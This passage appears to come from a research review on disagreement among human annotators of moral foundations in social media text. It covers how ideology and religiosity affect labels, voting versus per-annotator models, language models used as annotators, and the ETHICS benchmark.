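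*Moral and Affective Film Set (MAAFS)* reports a narrower test that used film clips instead of text. Participants rated how wrong the behaviour in each clip was, and the regressions had random intercepts for participants and clips. Economic, social and overall political orientation had no significant effect on the ratings. The estimates for economic and social orientation were fairly precise. One step along the social scale, for example, changed the average wrongness rating by somewhere between −.04 and .07 points. This agrees with the earlier finding that liberals and conservatives rank specific misdeeds in similar ways. But the test covered only the average over all clips, and the paper notes that people with different politics may respond differently to individual clips.

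### Evidence on religiosity

There is much less evidence on religiosity. No published study seems to have tested whether religious and secular annotators apply the purity label differently, although moral foundations theory predicts the clearest difference there.

The largest relevant dataset comes from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar and colleagues, 2021), for which people rated comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. The measure of religiosity was how important each person said religion was to them. The paper's regression had no intercepts for annotators or texts, so its standard errors for annotators' traits were probably too small.

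Maurer and colleagues reanalysed about 16% of these data in three subsets. Neither the importance of religion nor political affiliation had a main effect that held in all three. In all three, however, people rated a comment as less toxic if they were content to see it and more toxic if they wanted it removed. In at least two subsets, the link between wanting a comment removed and rating it toxic also varied with how important religion was to the person.

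These results are a poor test of religiosity because the regression controls for whether people want a comment removed, which is nearly the same judgment as calling it toxic. If devout people find blasphemous jokes more toxic and therefore want them removed, comparing devout and secular people who equally want a joke removed will show little difference, because the comparison has already adjusted for most of the effect. A better analysis would leave out controls like this one and include an interaction between religiosity and religious content.

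An apparent effect of religious affiliation can also be an accident of who labelled which comments. In the hate speech data, Maurer and colleagues found an interaction between being Hindu and the number of slang words, misspellings and non-Latin characters in a comment. When they looked at the comments, they found that Hindu annotators had happened to receive more of those with many such words, and had tended to rate them as not hateful.

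Another dataset makes it hard to separate religion from other traits. Akhtar and colleagues had tweets about Brexit and immigration labelled for hate speech by three Muslim immigrants to the UK and a control group of three researchers with a Western background. Golazizian and colleagues report that agreement among the six, measured by kappa, was .34. Even if the two groups disagreed consistently, the cause could be religion, the experience of migration, professional training or the habits of the six individuals.

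D3CODE includes a comment that would suit a proper test of whether religiosity explains disagreement. Its writer asks whether growing American support for things like abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. Most annotators called it offensive in the Arab, Indian, Latin American and North American regions, but not in Oceania, Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa or the region around China. This split doesn't follow any simple division between religious and secular places. One devout reader might see a plain statement of doctrine, while another might be upset that anyone would ask. Davani and colleagues recorded annotators' purity scores but did not list a measure of religiosity, so their data can't show which readers reacted in which way.

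### How group differences and individual habits fit together

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) studied whether information about annotators helps language models predict their individual ratings. According to Ren and colleagues, the improvement often came from learning how each annotator behaves, not from patterns shared by demographic groups. This result and the finding that conservatives rate some texts differently can both be true.

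A difference between groups can be large enough to change a dataset but too small to predict much about any one person. Suppose liberals mark authority in 12% of posts on average and conservatives in 14%, with a standard deviation of 4 points within each group. Replacing an all-liberal team with an all-conservative one would increase the number of authority marks by a sixth. In an evenly split team, however, ideology would account for only about 6% of the variation between annotators. If you picked one liberal and one conservative at random, the liberal would mark authority more often 36% of the time. A few hundred of a person's earlier labels would predict their next label much better than their politics would.

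An annotator's habits can also come from their ideology or religion. If a devout upbringing has made someone quick to notice purity, their past labels already reflect it. A model trained on those labels may predict the person's new labels well, and adding their religiosity would barely improve its predictions, even if religion is the reason for the habit.

Some of the conflict also comes from averaging over texts. In Sap and colleagues' study, conservatives rated some texts higher than other participants did and some lower. In CADE, the two moral clusters had the same average rating overall but differed on particular celebrities. An analysis that checks only whether a group gives higher or lower ratings overall can miss both patterns.

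A fairer way to test ideology through prediction is to use annotators whose labels weren't in the model's training data. The model would then have to predict their labels from their traits and the text, without information about their labeling habits. If adding ideology or religiosity improved its predictions for several hundred new annotators, especially on posts about religion, that would be good evidence that the trait matters. Thirteen students are too few for this test, because leaving out the only conservative would leave just one right-leaning person in the training data.

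## Combining the labels or modelling each annotator

Most people who use the MFTC or the MFRC train a classifier on one combined set of labels for each post, usually chosen by majority vote. Voting removes many careless mistakes, but it also removes readings that only a few annotators share. Some researchers instead train models to predict each annotator's labels. These models predict individual labels better, though some of what they learn may only be how readily each annotator assigns a label.

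### How majority vote works

Hoover and colleagues gave a tweet a label if at least half of its annotators had chosen it, and Trager and colleagues used the same rule for Reddit. Each label is decided separately, so if two of four annotators choose purity and the other two choose nonmoral, the tweet gets both labels. A tweet gets no label if it has three annotators and each chooses a different one.

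Under this rule, a post's chance of getting a label depends on the number of annotators. The table shows that chance when a given share of all possible annotators would apply the label, assuming the team picks annotators at random.

| Annotators | Votes needed | One in five would mark it | Half would mark it | Four in five would mark it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 4 | 2 | 18% | 69% | 97% |
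| 5 | 3 | 6% | 50% | 94% |

If one person in five would give a text a particular label, that label is three times as likely to become the official one with four annotators as with five. This matters for comparisons between topics, because 88% of the MFTC's election tweets had four annotators and 92% of its Black Lives Matter tweets had five. In the MFRC, about half of the political comments had four annotators, compared with a quarter of the comments about everyday life.

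Ties are also common. About 61% of the MFTC's majority labels from an even number of annotators were ties. In the election tweets, roughly 1,800 of the 3,400 moral labels were ties, so more than half would disappear if a tie counted as a no. Across the whole corpus, about one moral label in six depends on a tie.

Mokhberian and colleagues used "majority vote" differently in their noise audits, giving each text only its most common label and breaking ties at random. Two classifiers trained on "majority labels" from the same corpus may therefore have learned from different labels.

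The main argument for majority voting is that it removes most careless mistakes. If each annotator wrongly marks purity in 5% of posts, and their mistakes are unrelated, at least two of three will make the same mistake in only 0.7% of posts. But voting also discards a correct label when only one perceptive annotator gives it.

### Which annotators can win a vote

Suppose again that the team had picked three of the 13 known MFTC students at random for each tweet. Of the 286 possible panels, 42% would include at least one of the two right-leaning students. On 110 panels (38%), there would be exactly one, who would need a moderate or left-leaning colleague to agree. The two would sit together, and could outvote the third student, on only 11 panels (4%).

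With four annotators per panel, the tie rule would let the two right-leaning students assign a label by themselves whenever they were both on the panel, which would happen about 8% of the time. They could never do so on a panel of five.

The real assignment was not random. The two right-leaning students might have seen most of the tweets on one topic and none on another, so the true figures could be far from 4% and 42%.

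Hoover and colleagues call for better ways of combining labels and suggest cultural consensus theory as one basis. Such methods estimate how well each person knows the shared answers by how much they agree with everyone else, then give more weight to the better-informed people. This works well if a shared answer exists. But if a devout annotator sees purity where the others don't, the method could treat that person as poorly informed and give their labels even less weight than a plain vote would.

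### Training on shares of the vote

A classifier can also learn from the share of annotators who chose each label. If one annotator in four marks care, the target is .25 instead of a flat no. Researchers call these targets soft labels. Training minimises the cross-entropy,

−Σ *p*(*c*) log *q*(*c*)

where *p*(*c*) is the share of annotators who gave answer *c* and *q*(*c*) is the probability that the model gives it. The model loses least when its probabilities match the annotators' shares.

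Soft labels show how divided the annotators were, but not who was on which side. A model trained on them still makes the same prediction for everyone, and its measured accuracy depends heavily on the scoring method. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (van der Meer, Falk and colleagues, 2024) trained a small language model on soft labels for care, using a version of the MFTC with fewer nonmoral tweets. The model's F1 was 81.1 (out of 100) against the majority label, but only 51.2 when it was scored against each annotator's own labels and the results were averaged. That average counts annotators who labelled few tweets as much as those who labelled thousands, which may exaggerate the gap. Even so, someone who saw only the 81.1 would greatly overestimate how well the model predicts a typical annotator's labels.

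Van der Meer and colleagues also tested whether it helps to choose who labels each text. One of their methods picks the available annotator who has most often used the rarest label so far. On the MFTC, models trained with these methods predicted individual annotators' labels about as well as models trained with annotators picked at random. The average tweet had only four annotators, so there were few to choose from. In a dataset of chatbot conversations with about 73 annotators each, choosing annotators one at a time, even at random, matched the usual approach with over 30% fewer labels.

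### A layer for each annotator

Ren and colleagues kept all the individual MFTC labels and trained a model to predict how a particular annotator would label a particular tweet. They trained it separately for each foundation to choose between virtue, vice and absent. For purity, the options are purity, degradation and neither.

The language model BERT first turns tweet *i* into a list of 768 numbers, *h*ᵢ. An ordinary classifier then calculates a score for each answer,

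*l*ᵢ = *Wh*ᵢ + *b*

and converts the three scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by their sum. It makes the same prediction for every annotator. Ren and colleagues tested two ways of adding a layer that differs between annotators.

The **bias-only version** adds three numbers for annotator *j*, one for each answer:

*l*ᵢⱼ = *Wh*ᵢ + *b* + *B*ⱼ

Suppose the shared scores for "They serve shots where my grandmother's coffin stood" are −1 for purity, 0 for degradation and 1 for absent. The probabilities are then 9%, 24% and 67%, so the model predicts absent. If an annotator's biases of 0, 1 and −0.5 are added to those scores, the probabilities become 8%, 57% and 35%, and the model predicts degradation. To keep the biases centred on zero, training penalises the squared length of the average bias vector across all *N* annotators, ‖(1/*N*) Σⱼ *B*ⱼ‖².

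These biases are the same for every tweet. In the example, the annotator's bias raises the odds of choosing "degradation" over "absent" by the same factor whether the tweet is about a chapel or a late train.

The **linear version** lets annotators respond differently to different content. It compresses the tweet into 256 numbers, *z*ᵢ, and gives each annotator a separate set of weights for them:

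*z*ᵢ = tanh(*Vh*ᵢ + *v*)

*l*ᵢⱼ = *W*ⱼ*z*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ

In terms of the regression in the previous section, the bias-only version gives each annotator an intercept. The linear version adds slopes, so it can represent someone who sees degradation in tweets about holy places but not in tweets about trains. It uses 771 numbers per annotator, compared with three for the bias-only version.

The model was tested on new tweets labelled by annotators who were already in the training data. The table gives F1 on individual labels, averaged over the three answers.

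| Foundation | BERT alone | Bias-only version | Linear version | Gain, BERT to linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 67.4 | 70.2 | 75.1 | 7.7 |
| Fairness | 69.7 | 71.1 | 74.9 | 5.2 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | 64.3 | 70.0 | 7.9 |
| Authority | 57.3 | 64.6 | 71.3 | 14.0 |
| Purity | 56.3 | 62.7 | 72.9 | 16.6 |
| Mean | 62.6 | 66.8 | 72.8 | 10.2 |

Ren and colleagues link the pattern of gains to the division between individualising and binding foundations. Authority and purity fit this account, but loyalty gained hardly more than care. Authority and purity also had the most room to improve, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the linear version also closed more of the gap to a perfect score for them. It closed 38% of the gap for purity and 33% for authority, compared with 24% for care and 21% for loyalty.

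In one place, the paper gives purity's average gain on the virtue and vice labels alone as 19.3 points, slightly below authority's 19.9, but its scores for those two labels work out to 24.3. Who does the labelling therefore seems to matter most for purity.

### Perspective or readiness to tick a box

A model can get better at predicting someone's labels without learning anything about their moral outlook. Ren and colleagues replaced the learned biases with each annotator's relative label frequencies, P(*c*|*a*) / P(*c*), which is how often annotator *a* gives answer *c* divided by how often all annotators give it. Someone who marks purity in 18% of tweets, when the average is 9%, gets a ratio of 2. These simple ratios predicted the labels about as well as the learned biases.

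Ren and colleagues still argue that the biases contain more than frequencies, because the two differ in size even when they point in the same direction. They may be right, but the extra information did not noticeably improve the predictions. The bias-only version accounts for 4.2 of the 10.2 points gained overall, and for about half of the gain on authority. The simplest explanation for those 4.2 points is that some people tick a box more readily than others.

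The other 6 points are better evidence of differences in how people read, since the linear version can use a tweet's content. Some of this gain could still come from how the team assigned tweets. If an annotator labelled only #MeToo tweets, the annotator's weights could reflect the topic rather than the person. Repeating the comparison within one topic, using only people who labelled the same tweets, would help separate the topic's effect from the annotator's. Connecting any remaining differences to ideology would also require the annotators' questionnaires.

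A more flexible layer needs many labels from each person. In a later paper than the noise audits, Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, gave each annotator a list of numbers, *f*ⱼ, and added it to the numbers for the text, *e*ᵢ, before a shared final layer. Because that layer is linear,

*W*(*e*ᵢ + *f*ⱼ) + *b* = (*We*ᵢ + *b*) + *Wf*ⱼ

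The last term does not depend on the text, so this design is effectively another bias-only model. On three datasets about offensiveness, irony and toxicity, it predicted individual labels better than a model with a separate output layer for each annotator (69.7 against 61.9 on the offensiveness data). The model with separate layers also did worse than a model trained only on combined labels.

The amount of data per annotator probably explains why this result differs from the success of Ren and colleagues' linear version. The average MFTC annotator labelled thousands of tweets, while each annotator in the irony dataset labelled about 200 texts. With a few hundred labels, a model can learn how readily a person uses a category but may not learn which kinds of text that person reads differently.

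### Why predicting individuals can make the combined label worse

Many users still need one answer per text. Ren and colleagues got one by having their model predict the answers of all 23 annotators in the data, averaging the probabilities and taking the most likely answer. They compared this with an ordinary BERT classifier trained on combined labels. The bias-only version of their model predicted combined labels about as well as the ordinary classifier, but the linear version did much worse, especially where it had gained most on individual labels.

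Their explanation is that the model had to predict how annotators would label tweets on topics they had never seen. If an annotator's training tweets were all about Hurricane Sandy, the model has little basis for predicting how that person would label a tweet about Donald Trump, and averaging 23 such predictions adds noise.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the linear version. A tweet's official label is usually the vote of three to five annotators, but the model averaged its predictions for all 23. If the other 18 or more would have read the tweet differently, the model could predict every annotator's label correctly and still miss the official one. Averaging only the predictions for the people who labelled that tweet would be a fairer test, although it would not help with tweets that nobody has labelled.

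### Learning a new annotator from a few examples

If every new annotator had to label thousands of posts, it would be too expensive to include many conservatives or religious people. Golazizian and colleagues therefore tested a cheaper method on their Reddit dataset, in which the same 24 students labelled every post. They trained a shared model on the full labels of a few students, then adapted a copy to each of the others using 16 to 128 of that person's labels.

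The main task was to predict whether each student would call a post moral. A model trained on all 24 students' labels had an average F1 of .776. When the first stage used six students and the second used 128 random examples from each of the other 18, the score was .798. With 16 examples from each, it was .795. Golazizian and colleagues count both versions as using a quarter of the original labelling because they leave out the second-stage examples. With those included, the share is about 30% for 128 examples and 26% for 16.

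These savings are more impressive than the scores. The average student called 64% of the posts moral. If the F1 is for the answer "moral", as the paper's other scores suggest, a program that called every post moral would score about .78 for such a student. The adapted models barely improve on this, so they may have learned little about what each student considers moral.

The results for care are weak too. The adapted model scored .483 with a quarter of the students in the first stage, compared with .469 for a model trained on everyone's full labels. But the standard model scored .490 with only three quarters of the labels, so the differences are probably mostly noise.

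Golazizian and colleagues did not test loyalty, authority or purity, which would be harder to learn from a few random examples. If someone marks purity in 2% of posts, 16 random posts have a 72% chance of including none that they would mark. Choosing posts about religion, bodies and disgust would work better. If nobody in the first group of annotators is devout, the shared model may never learn to detect the features of a text that a devout reader would notice, and 16 examples are unlikely to make up for that.

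Trager and colleagues tried to personalise predictions for the MFRC without any training. They gave large language models 10 to 30 comments with one annotator's labels, then asked them to predict that annotator's labels on other comments. For comparison, they gave the models definitions from the annotation manual. They report "modest gains" from personalisation in the main text but call the study inconclusive in the appendix.

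The more cautious description fits the numbers better. The table averages the results over six annotators for one of the models, Qwen3-30B.

| Measure | 30 examples from the annotator | Definitions from the manual |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard score | .62 | .44 |
| F1 averaged over labels | .29 | .28 |

The Jaccard score measures how much the predicted labels overlap with the annotator's on each comment. Because most Reddit comments have no moral label, a model can score well by usually predicting none. The examples may have led Qwen3 to predict fewer labels without improving its predictions of which comments the annotator would label. A stronger test would give the model another annotator's examples. If those helped just as much, the model would have learned about the task in general rather than about the individual annotator.

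### When one combined label is defensible

One label per text is reasonable when annotators mostly agree and researchers want to find clear examples in a large collection. For example, agreement on loyalty in the Black Lives Matter tweets had a kappa of .64. Voting on those labels mainly removes careless mistakes, and a single classifier is easier to check than 23 simulated annotators. Combined labels can also be good enough for tracking a topic over time if the number of annotators per post and the rule for ties stay the same.

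Combined labels are much harder to defend for purity, where agreement is low and a single vote often decides the label. They are also unsuitable for studying how liberals and conservatives read the same text, because combining the votes removes the differences between them. And when annotators judge whether something is wrong, combining their labels can make the moral view of the majority of those annotators look like the correct answer.

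Even with a model of each annotator, someone who wants a single label for a new post, which nobody has annotated, must choose which people the model should imitate. Jury learning, which Mokhberian and colleagues describe in their paper on crowdsourced annotators, makes this choice explicit by letting developers set the mix of people whose predicted labels decide the result. This is more honest than letting the mix depend on who was available. But a politically balanced jury built from the 13 known MFTC students would give close to half of its votes to simulations of the same two people, and those simulations would also copy any habits of theirs that have nothing to do with politics.

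Researchers who have the individual labels can at least check how much the voting rule matters by running their analysis twice, once with every text that any annotator marked and once with only those that more than half marked. If a finding about purity holds under only one rule, it depends on how the researchers counted the votes.

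## Using language models as annotators

Labelling posts by hand is slow, and recruiting a politically mixed group of annotators makes it more expensive. A language model can label a whole corpus at little cost. Models trained on human labels reproduce those labels fairly well, and usually better than models given only instructions. But most tests treat the human labels as correct, and since these come largely from liberal students, a high score mainly shows that a model labels posts as those students do. There is much less evidence on whether models favour one political group's readings.

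Researchers can prompt a language model with a post and a description of the foundations (zero-shot prompting), or add a few labelled examples (few-shot prompting). They can also fine-tune a model by continuing its training on thousands of human labels, or have people accept or correct the labels a model produces. Prompting needs little or no labelled data, so it suits new topics. Fine-tuning requires a corpus like the MFRC, and the model learns whatever that corpus's annotators tended to notice or miss.

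### Prompting and fine-tuning

Trager and colleagues tested prompting and fine-tuning on the MFRC, treating the majority vote as the correct answer. They prompted two small models, Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B, with either no examples or five, and fine-tuned Llama and the much smaller BERT. The table gives the best F1 for each approach. The prompted column slightly overstates how well prompting works, because each label's score is the best from eight combinations of model and prompt.

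| Label | Prompted Llama or Ministral | Fine-tuned Llama | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | .44 | .54 | .62 |
| Equality | .33 | .52 | .58 |
| Proportionality | .21 | .28 | .37 |
| Loyalty | .21 | .40 | .45 |
| Authority | .25 | .36 | .40 |
| Purity | .21 | .31 | .51 |
| Thin morality | .26 | .27 | .39 |

BERT did best on every label, and its lead over fine-tuned Llama was largest for purity. Part of the reason may be that the team updated all of BERT's parameters but far fewer of Llama's.

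Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B are old models, but larger ones have also performed poorly with prompting alone. In *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis*, GPT-4 reached an F1 of .53 for care on the same corpus. Its accuracy was much higher, at 90% to 98% depending on the foundation, but mainly because it correctly left labels off the many comments that didn't need them.

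In *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*, Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on 2,983 posts. Its average F1 was .22 with no examples in the prompt, .32 with a few and .53 after fine-tuning, compared with .48 for fine-tuned BERT. A method that counts words from a dictionary scored .27, better than GPT-3.5 with no examples. With no examples, GPT-3.5 had about 13 times the human annotators' odds of calling a post moral, but with a few examples it had nearly twice their odds of calling a post nonmoral. The same model could therefore give very different estimates of how common moral language is, depending on the prompt.

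More recent results still favour fine-tuning on Reddit. In *Less Is Moral*, Fu and Rizoiu (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and added information about cooperation and hate speech. The model scored .72 on the MFRC (.69 in another of the paper's tables), compared with .48 for MoVA, a method that prompts a commercial model, and .40 for a prompted 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. These scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table above, because Fu and Rizoiu probably counted a foundation as present if any annotator marked it.

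Prompting did better than fine-tuning on 132 short scenarios that psychologists had written to show violations of particular foundations. Qwen scored .79, MoVA .69 and the fine-tuned model .67. Fu and Rizoiu suggest that training on concrete, opinionated posts prepared their model poorly for more abstract material. It may also be that a model needs only to know the theory to label a scenario written to illustrate purity, whereas to match the labels on a Reddit comment it also has to learn what a handful of students counted as purity.

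### Comparing models with individual annotators

Annotators disagree so much that many of them would not score much higher than an F1 of .5 themselves. Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues therefore gave people and models the same test in *Large Language Models meet moral values* (2025). They removed one annotator at a time, took the majority vote of the others, and measured how well both the removed annotator and the model matched that vote.

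The table shows results for MFRC comments about everyday life. GPT-4 first decided whether each comment was moral and then chose the foundations. The average for annotators gives more weight to those who labelled more comments.

| Foundation | Average annotator | GPT-4 | Best annotator | GPT-4 on the best annotator's comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | .73 | .83 | .87 | .87 |
| Fairness | .53 | .54 | .61 | .62 |
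| Loyalty | .35 | .39 | .49 | .39 |
| Authority | .21 | .23 | .67 | .23 |
| Purity | .29 | .39 | .40 | .29 |

For every foundation, GPT-4 matched the majority label at least slightly better than the average annotator did. This may be because a model trained on many people's writing comes closer to a typical reading than a single person with individual habits.

The best annotators clearly beat GPT-4 on all three binding foundations, but this is only weak evidence that the model misses something a perceptive person sees, because few comments seem to have had these labels. The recall scores for authority are all multiples of a quarter, so probably only four comments had that label, and the same reasoning gives about 14 for purity and 18 for loyalty. Picking the best of six people on so few comments also favours people who got lucky.

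Bulla and colleagues had also removed many difficult cases. They dropped comments that some annotators called nonmoral and others linked to a foundation, along with labels from annotators who were unsure. Only about half of the everyday comments remained. The results therefore show how GPT-4 handles relatively clear cases, and leave out many cases where ideology or religiosity would be most likely to matter.

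### Estimating the correct label

Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, kept the disagreements and used them to estimate how reliable each annotator was. Their method assumes that every text has a true label that nobody observes directly. For one foundation, the probability that text *i* has true label *k* is

P(*z*ᵢ = *k*) ∝ *π*ₖ ∏ⱼ *θ*ⱼₖ(*y*ᵢⱼ)

Here *π*ₖ is how common label *k* is, *y*ᵢⱼ is the answer annotator *j* gave, and *θ*ⱼₖ(*y*ᵢⱼ) is the chance that this annotator gives that answer when the true label is *k*. The method estimates *π* and *θ* together, so an annotator whose answers fit the overall pattern gets more weight.

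The language model is included as one more annotator, so its labels help determine the truth it is scored against. Its label can greatly change the estimate for a single comment. In the reported results for Reddit, people missed 55.4% of purity comments on average and wrongly marked 3.7% of the others, while Claude Sonnet 4 missed 7.9% and wrongly marked 9.5%. If purity appears in 10% of comments and only one of three typical human annotators marks a particular comment as purity, the probability that it expresses purity is 31%. Adding Claude's label raises this to 81% if Claude marks purity and lowers it to 4% if it doesn't.

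The problem is worse for the news corpus, which had only about 1.3 human labels per passage. Once added, the model supplied more than two fifths of the labels used to estimate the truth.

Skorski and Landowska tested Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick on the Twitter, Reddit and news corpora. On average, the models missed 19.4% of the texts that expressed a foundation, compared with 52.7% for people, and wrongly marked 16.1% of the other texts as expressing it, compared with 10.1% for people. The models usually ranked in the top quarter of annotators, but on Reddit they were ranked against only six people. DeepSeek and Llama both came last at judging whether a comment expressed any foundation at all.

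In *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, the same two researchers came to the opposite conclusion, that models miss too much moral content. In that study, they counted a foundation as present if any annotator had marked it. For each foundation, the table shows the share of Reddit comments expressing it that Claude Sonnet 4 missed in each study.

| Foundation | Missed when one annotator's mark is enough | Missed when the truth is estimated |
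|---|---|---|
| Care | 31.6% | 5.3% |
| Fairness | 49.3% | 12.3% |
| Loyalty | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Authority | 57.3% | 16.5% |
| Purity | 69.5% | 7.9% |

Most of the gap probably comes from how each study treats a label that only one person chose. Such a label is always correct under the any-annotator rule, while the estimated truth counts many of them as mistakes. If a devout student was the only one to notice purity in a comment, a model that misses it is penalised under the any-annotator rule but may be rewarded under the estimated truth. Claude's output also seems to have changed, since the reported rates imply that it marked loyalty in about 14% of comments in one study and at least 19.5% in the other.

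Skorski and Landowska also asked an independent expert about posts in which a model had found much more moral content than the annotators had. The expert usually agreed with the model. This is useful evidence, but it comes from one person and from posts selected because the model had found more moral content. Some of the labels also depend on very broad readings of the foundations. Claude marked authority in a comment urging someone to report a stolen cat, because the comment appeals to the police. It marked all five foundations in a complaint about a therapist who broke a confidence, including purity because confidentiality is "sacred".

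Fu and Rizoiu used a better design to check their model on tweets about COVID-19. Three people labelled 100 tweets without seeing the model's predictions, so the predictions could not influence them.

### Do models lean towards one group's readings?

If most annotators share an outlook, a majority vote has a similar problem to an estimated truth. Suppose that a mostly secular team marks purity in 20 of 1,000 comments, and that devout readers would mark the same 20 and 20 more. A model that matched the devout readers' labels exactly would have an F1 of .67 against the team's labels. A model that found only 14 of the team's 20 and wrongly added six others would score .70. Choosing the model with the higher score would mean choosing the one that is worse at labeling religious comments.

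*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), a study of ethical judgments, avoids part of this problem by treating the majority label as a point of comparison, not as moral truth. It also compares the reasons people and models choose for their answers. A similar check would help with foundation labels, because a model could mark purity for a reason no annotator had in mind. Agreement among several models is weak evidence that their labels are right. In *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), which covers moralising language in several genres, models agreed with one another about as much as people did, yet two of the weakest models gave the most consistent answers across prompts.

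Abdurahman and colleagues tested whether zero-shot GPT-3.5 agreed more with some annotators than with others. The odds of agreement were 4% lower for more conservative annotators. This is a small difference. If the model agreed with 80% of one annotator's labels, it would agree with about 79% of a more conservative annotator's.

Other results from Abdurahman and colleagues suggest that even this estimate is unreliable. They report that valuing care more highly multiplied the odds of agreement with the model by about 313, enough to turn 50% agreement into 99.7%. According to Trager and colleagues, the posts came from the MFRC, which had only five or six main annotators. Abdurahman and colleagues report effects for at least ten traits, too many to separate with so few people. The model also agreed less with annotators who valued equality, which doesn't fit a simple liberal lean.

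The news corpus would allow a better test because it has hundreds of annotators. Skorski and Landowska say their method could include annotators' backgrounds, but they did not include them.

### Simulating conservative or religious annotators

A team that can't recruit conservatives might prompt a model to label posts as a conservative would. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of research on psychological tests for models, describes a 2023 study by Simmons in which models prompted with a political identity gave moral reasons that suited it. Simmons called this "moral mimicry".

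But writing an argument that sounds conservative is different from noticing what conservatives notice in somebody else's post. Graham, Nosek and Haidt found that people exaggerate the moral differences between liberals and conservatives, and a model trained on people's writing could easily learn the same stereotypes.

Running the prompt many times would not create a varied group either. When Abdurahman and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer the MFQ-2 questionnaire 1,000 times, the variance of its answers was 43 to 121 times smaller than among people from 19 populations. Newer models may vary more, but a simulated panel of conservatives would still need to reproduce the disagreements among real conservatives as well as their average answers.

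None of these studies compares simulated labels with those of real conservative or religious annotators. A test would check whether a conservative prompt brings the model's labels closer to those of real conservatives than an ordinary prompt does, and do the same with a separate prompt for religious people. It should also compare the labels post by post, because a prompt could make the model use the purity label about as often as real annotators do, but on the wrong posts. Without such evidence, simulated labels are better used for finding posts that real annotators might disagree about than for replacing those annotators.

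### Showing annotators a model's label

Having people check a model's labels seems like a sensible compromise. In *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?*, Islam and Goldwasser (2025) built a tool for this and tried it on social media posts about vaccination. Annotators saw the foundation a model had chosen and its explanation, then accepted or corrected the label. Islam and Goldwasser report that this made annotation more accurate and less demanding.

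When a model suggests labels, annotators may accept a plausible one they would not have chosen themselves. In one post, the writer accuses Fox News hosts of following strict COVID rules while telling viewers that masks and vaccines are a liberal plot. The model labelled this cheating because the writer describes the hosts as hypocrites. That is reasonable, but an annotator without the suggestion might have thought first of betrayal, since the writer also describes the hosts as misleading their own audience.

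In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how strongly suggested labels affect annotators. They recruited 410 crowd workers to label quotes from community conversations, including 200 quotes from New York about vaccines and health. Five people labelled each quote. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's labels as plain text, as text that disclosed they came from AI, or already highlighted on the screen.

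The share of GPT-4's labels that at least three of the five annotators also chose was 40% without suggestions and 81% to 87% with them, depending on the format. The share that all five chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%. Annotators felt more confident with suggestions but did not work faster, although they also had to answer an extra question about them.

The suggestions changed the results too. People who saw no suggestions gave the label "basing decisions on data" to four quotes, while those who saw them as plain text gave it to 19. The same GPT-4 labels had an average F1 of .47 against the independent labels and .79 against the labels of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

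These labels were themes such as mistrust of vaccines, and trained students might resist suggestions better than crowd workers. But moral foundation labels are also subjective, so a similar effect seems likely. The effect could be especially damaging for purity. If a model suggests "nonmoral" for the post about serving shots where a grandmother's coffin stood, a devout annotator who would have marked purity may decide the model is right.

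Some of the changes annotators make after seeing a model's suggestions may be improvements, because a suggestion can draw attention to something they overlooked. Researchers could check this by including some deliberately wrong suggestions and counting how often annotators accept them. They could also ask annotators to choose their own labels before seeing the model's, and keep both versions. At a minimum, researchers should give a random share of the posts to annotators who see no suggestions, and test the model only on those posts.

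## Building and judging benchmarks of right and wrong

Many tests of language models rely on people's judgments of whether an act is wrong, not on labels for the concerns a text expresses. ETHICS, the best known of these tests, keeps mainly cases on which nearly all annotators agreed. This makes its labels clear but removes many of the cases that could show whose judgments a model follows. Scruples preserves disagreement among annotators, as does the Moral Integrity Corpus, which also records its annotators' politics.

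### Five kinds of scenario

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS to test whether language models can predict widely shared moral judgments. ETHICS has over 130,000 examples in five parts. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote most of the examples. The data come from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain.

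The table gives one example from each part. The justice example is an ETHICS item that *Agreement Is Not Alignment* reused, and the others are from the original paper.

| Part | Approximate size | Example | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 27,000 | A seller claims to deserve good publicity from a customer because the truck was nice | Whether the claim is reasonable |
| Virtue ethics | 38,000 | Eric sees a man running for the lift and presses the button to close the door | Whether a trait, such as "rude", fits |
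| Deontology | 25,000 | Asked to walk a dog, someone objects that the neighbours don't walk theirs | Whether the excuse is reasonable |
| Utilitarianism | 23,000 pairs | Eating a sour apple, or eating a capsule of laundry detergent | Which is more pleasant |
| Commonsense morality | 22,000 | "I kicked my dog" | Whether the act is clearly wrong |

About half of the commonsense scenarios are one or two sentences long. The rest are longer posts from r/AmItheAsshole, which also supplied comments for the MFRC.

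Hendrycks and colleagues avoided disagreement from the start. They told the writers of short commonsense scenarios to describe one act that was clearly wrong and another that was not. They also left out divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and removed Reddit posts that were highly political or sexual.

### Which foundations the scenarios involve

ETHICS has no foundation labels, and none of its parts is devoted to loyalty, authority or purity. Judging by the examples, it is mostly about care and fairness. The justice part covers both halves of fairness, with some items about treating similar people alike and others about what people deserve.

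Authority and loyalty seem to come up mostly in minor ways. Some deontology items concern the duties of a role, such as whether a high school teacher should give students feedback, but having such duties is different from deferring to someone of higher rank. The utilitarianism items hardly involve moral judgment, because workers only ranked scenarios by how pleasant they would be for the person in them.

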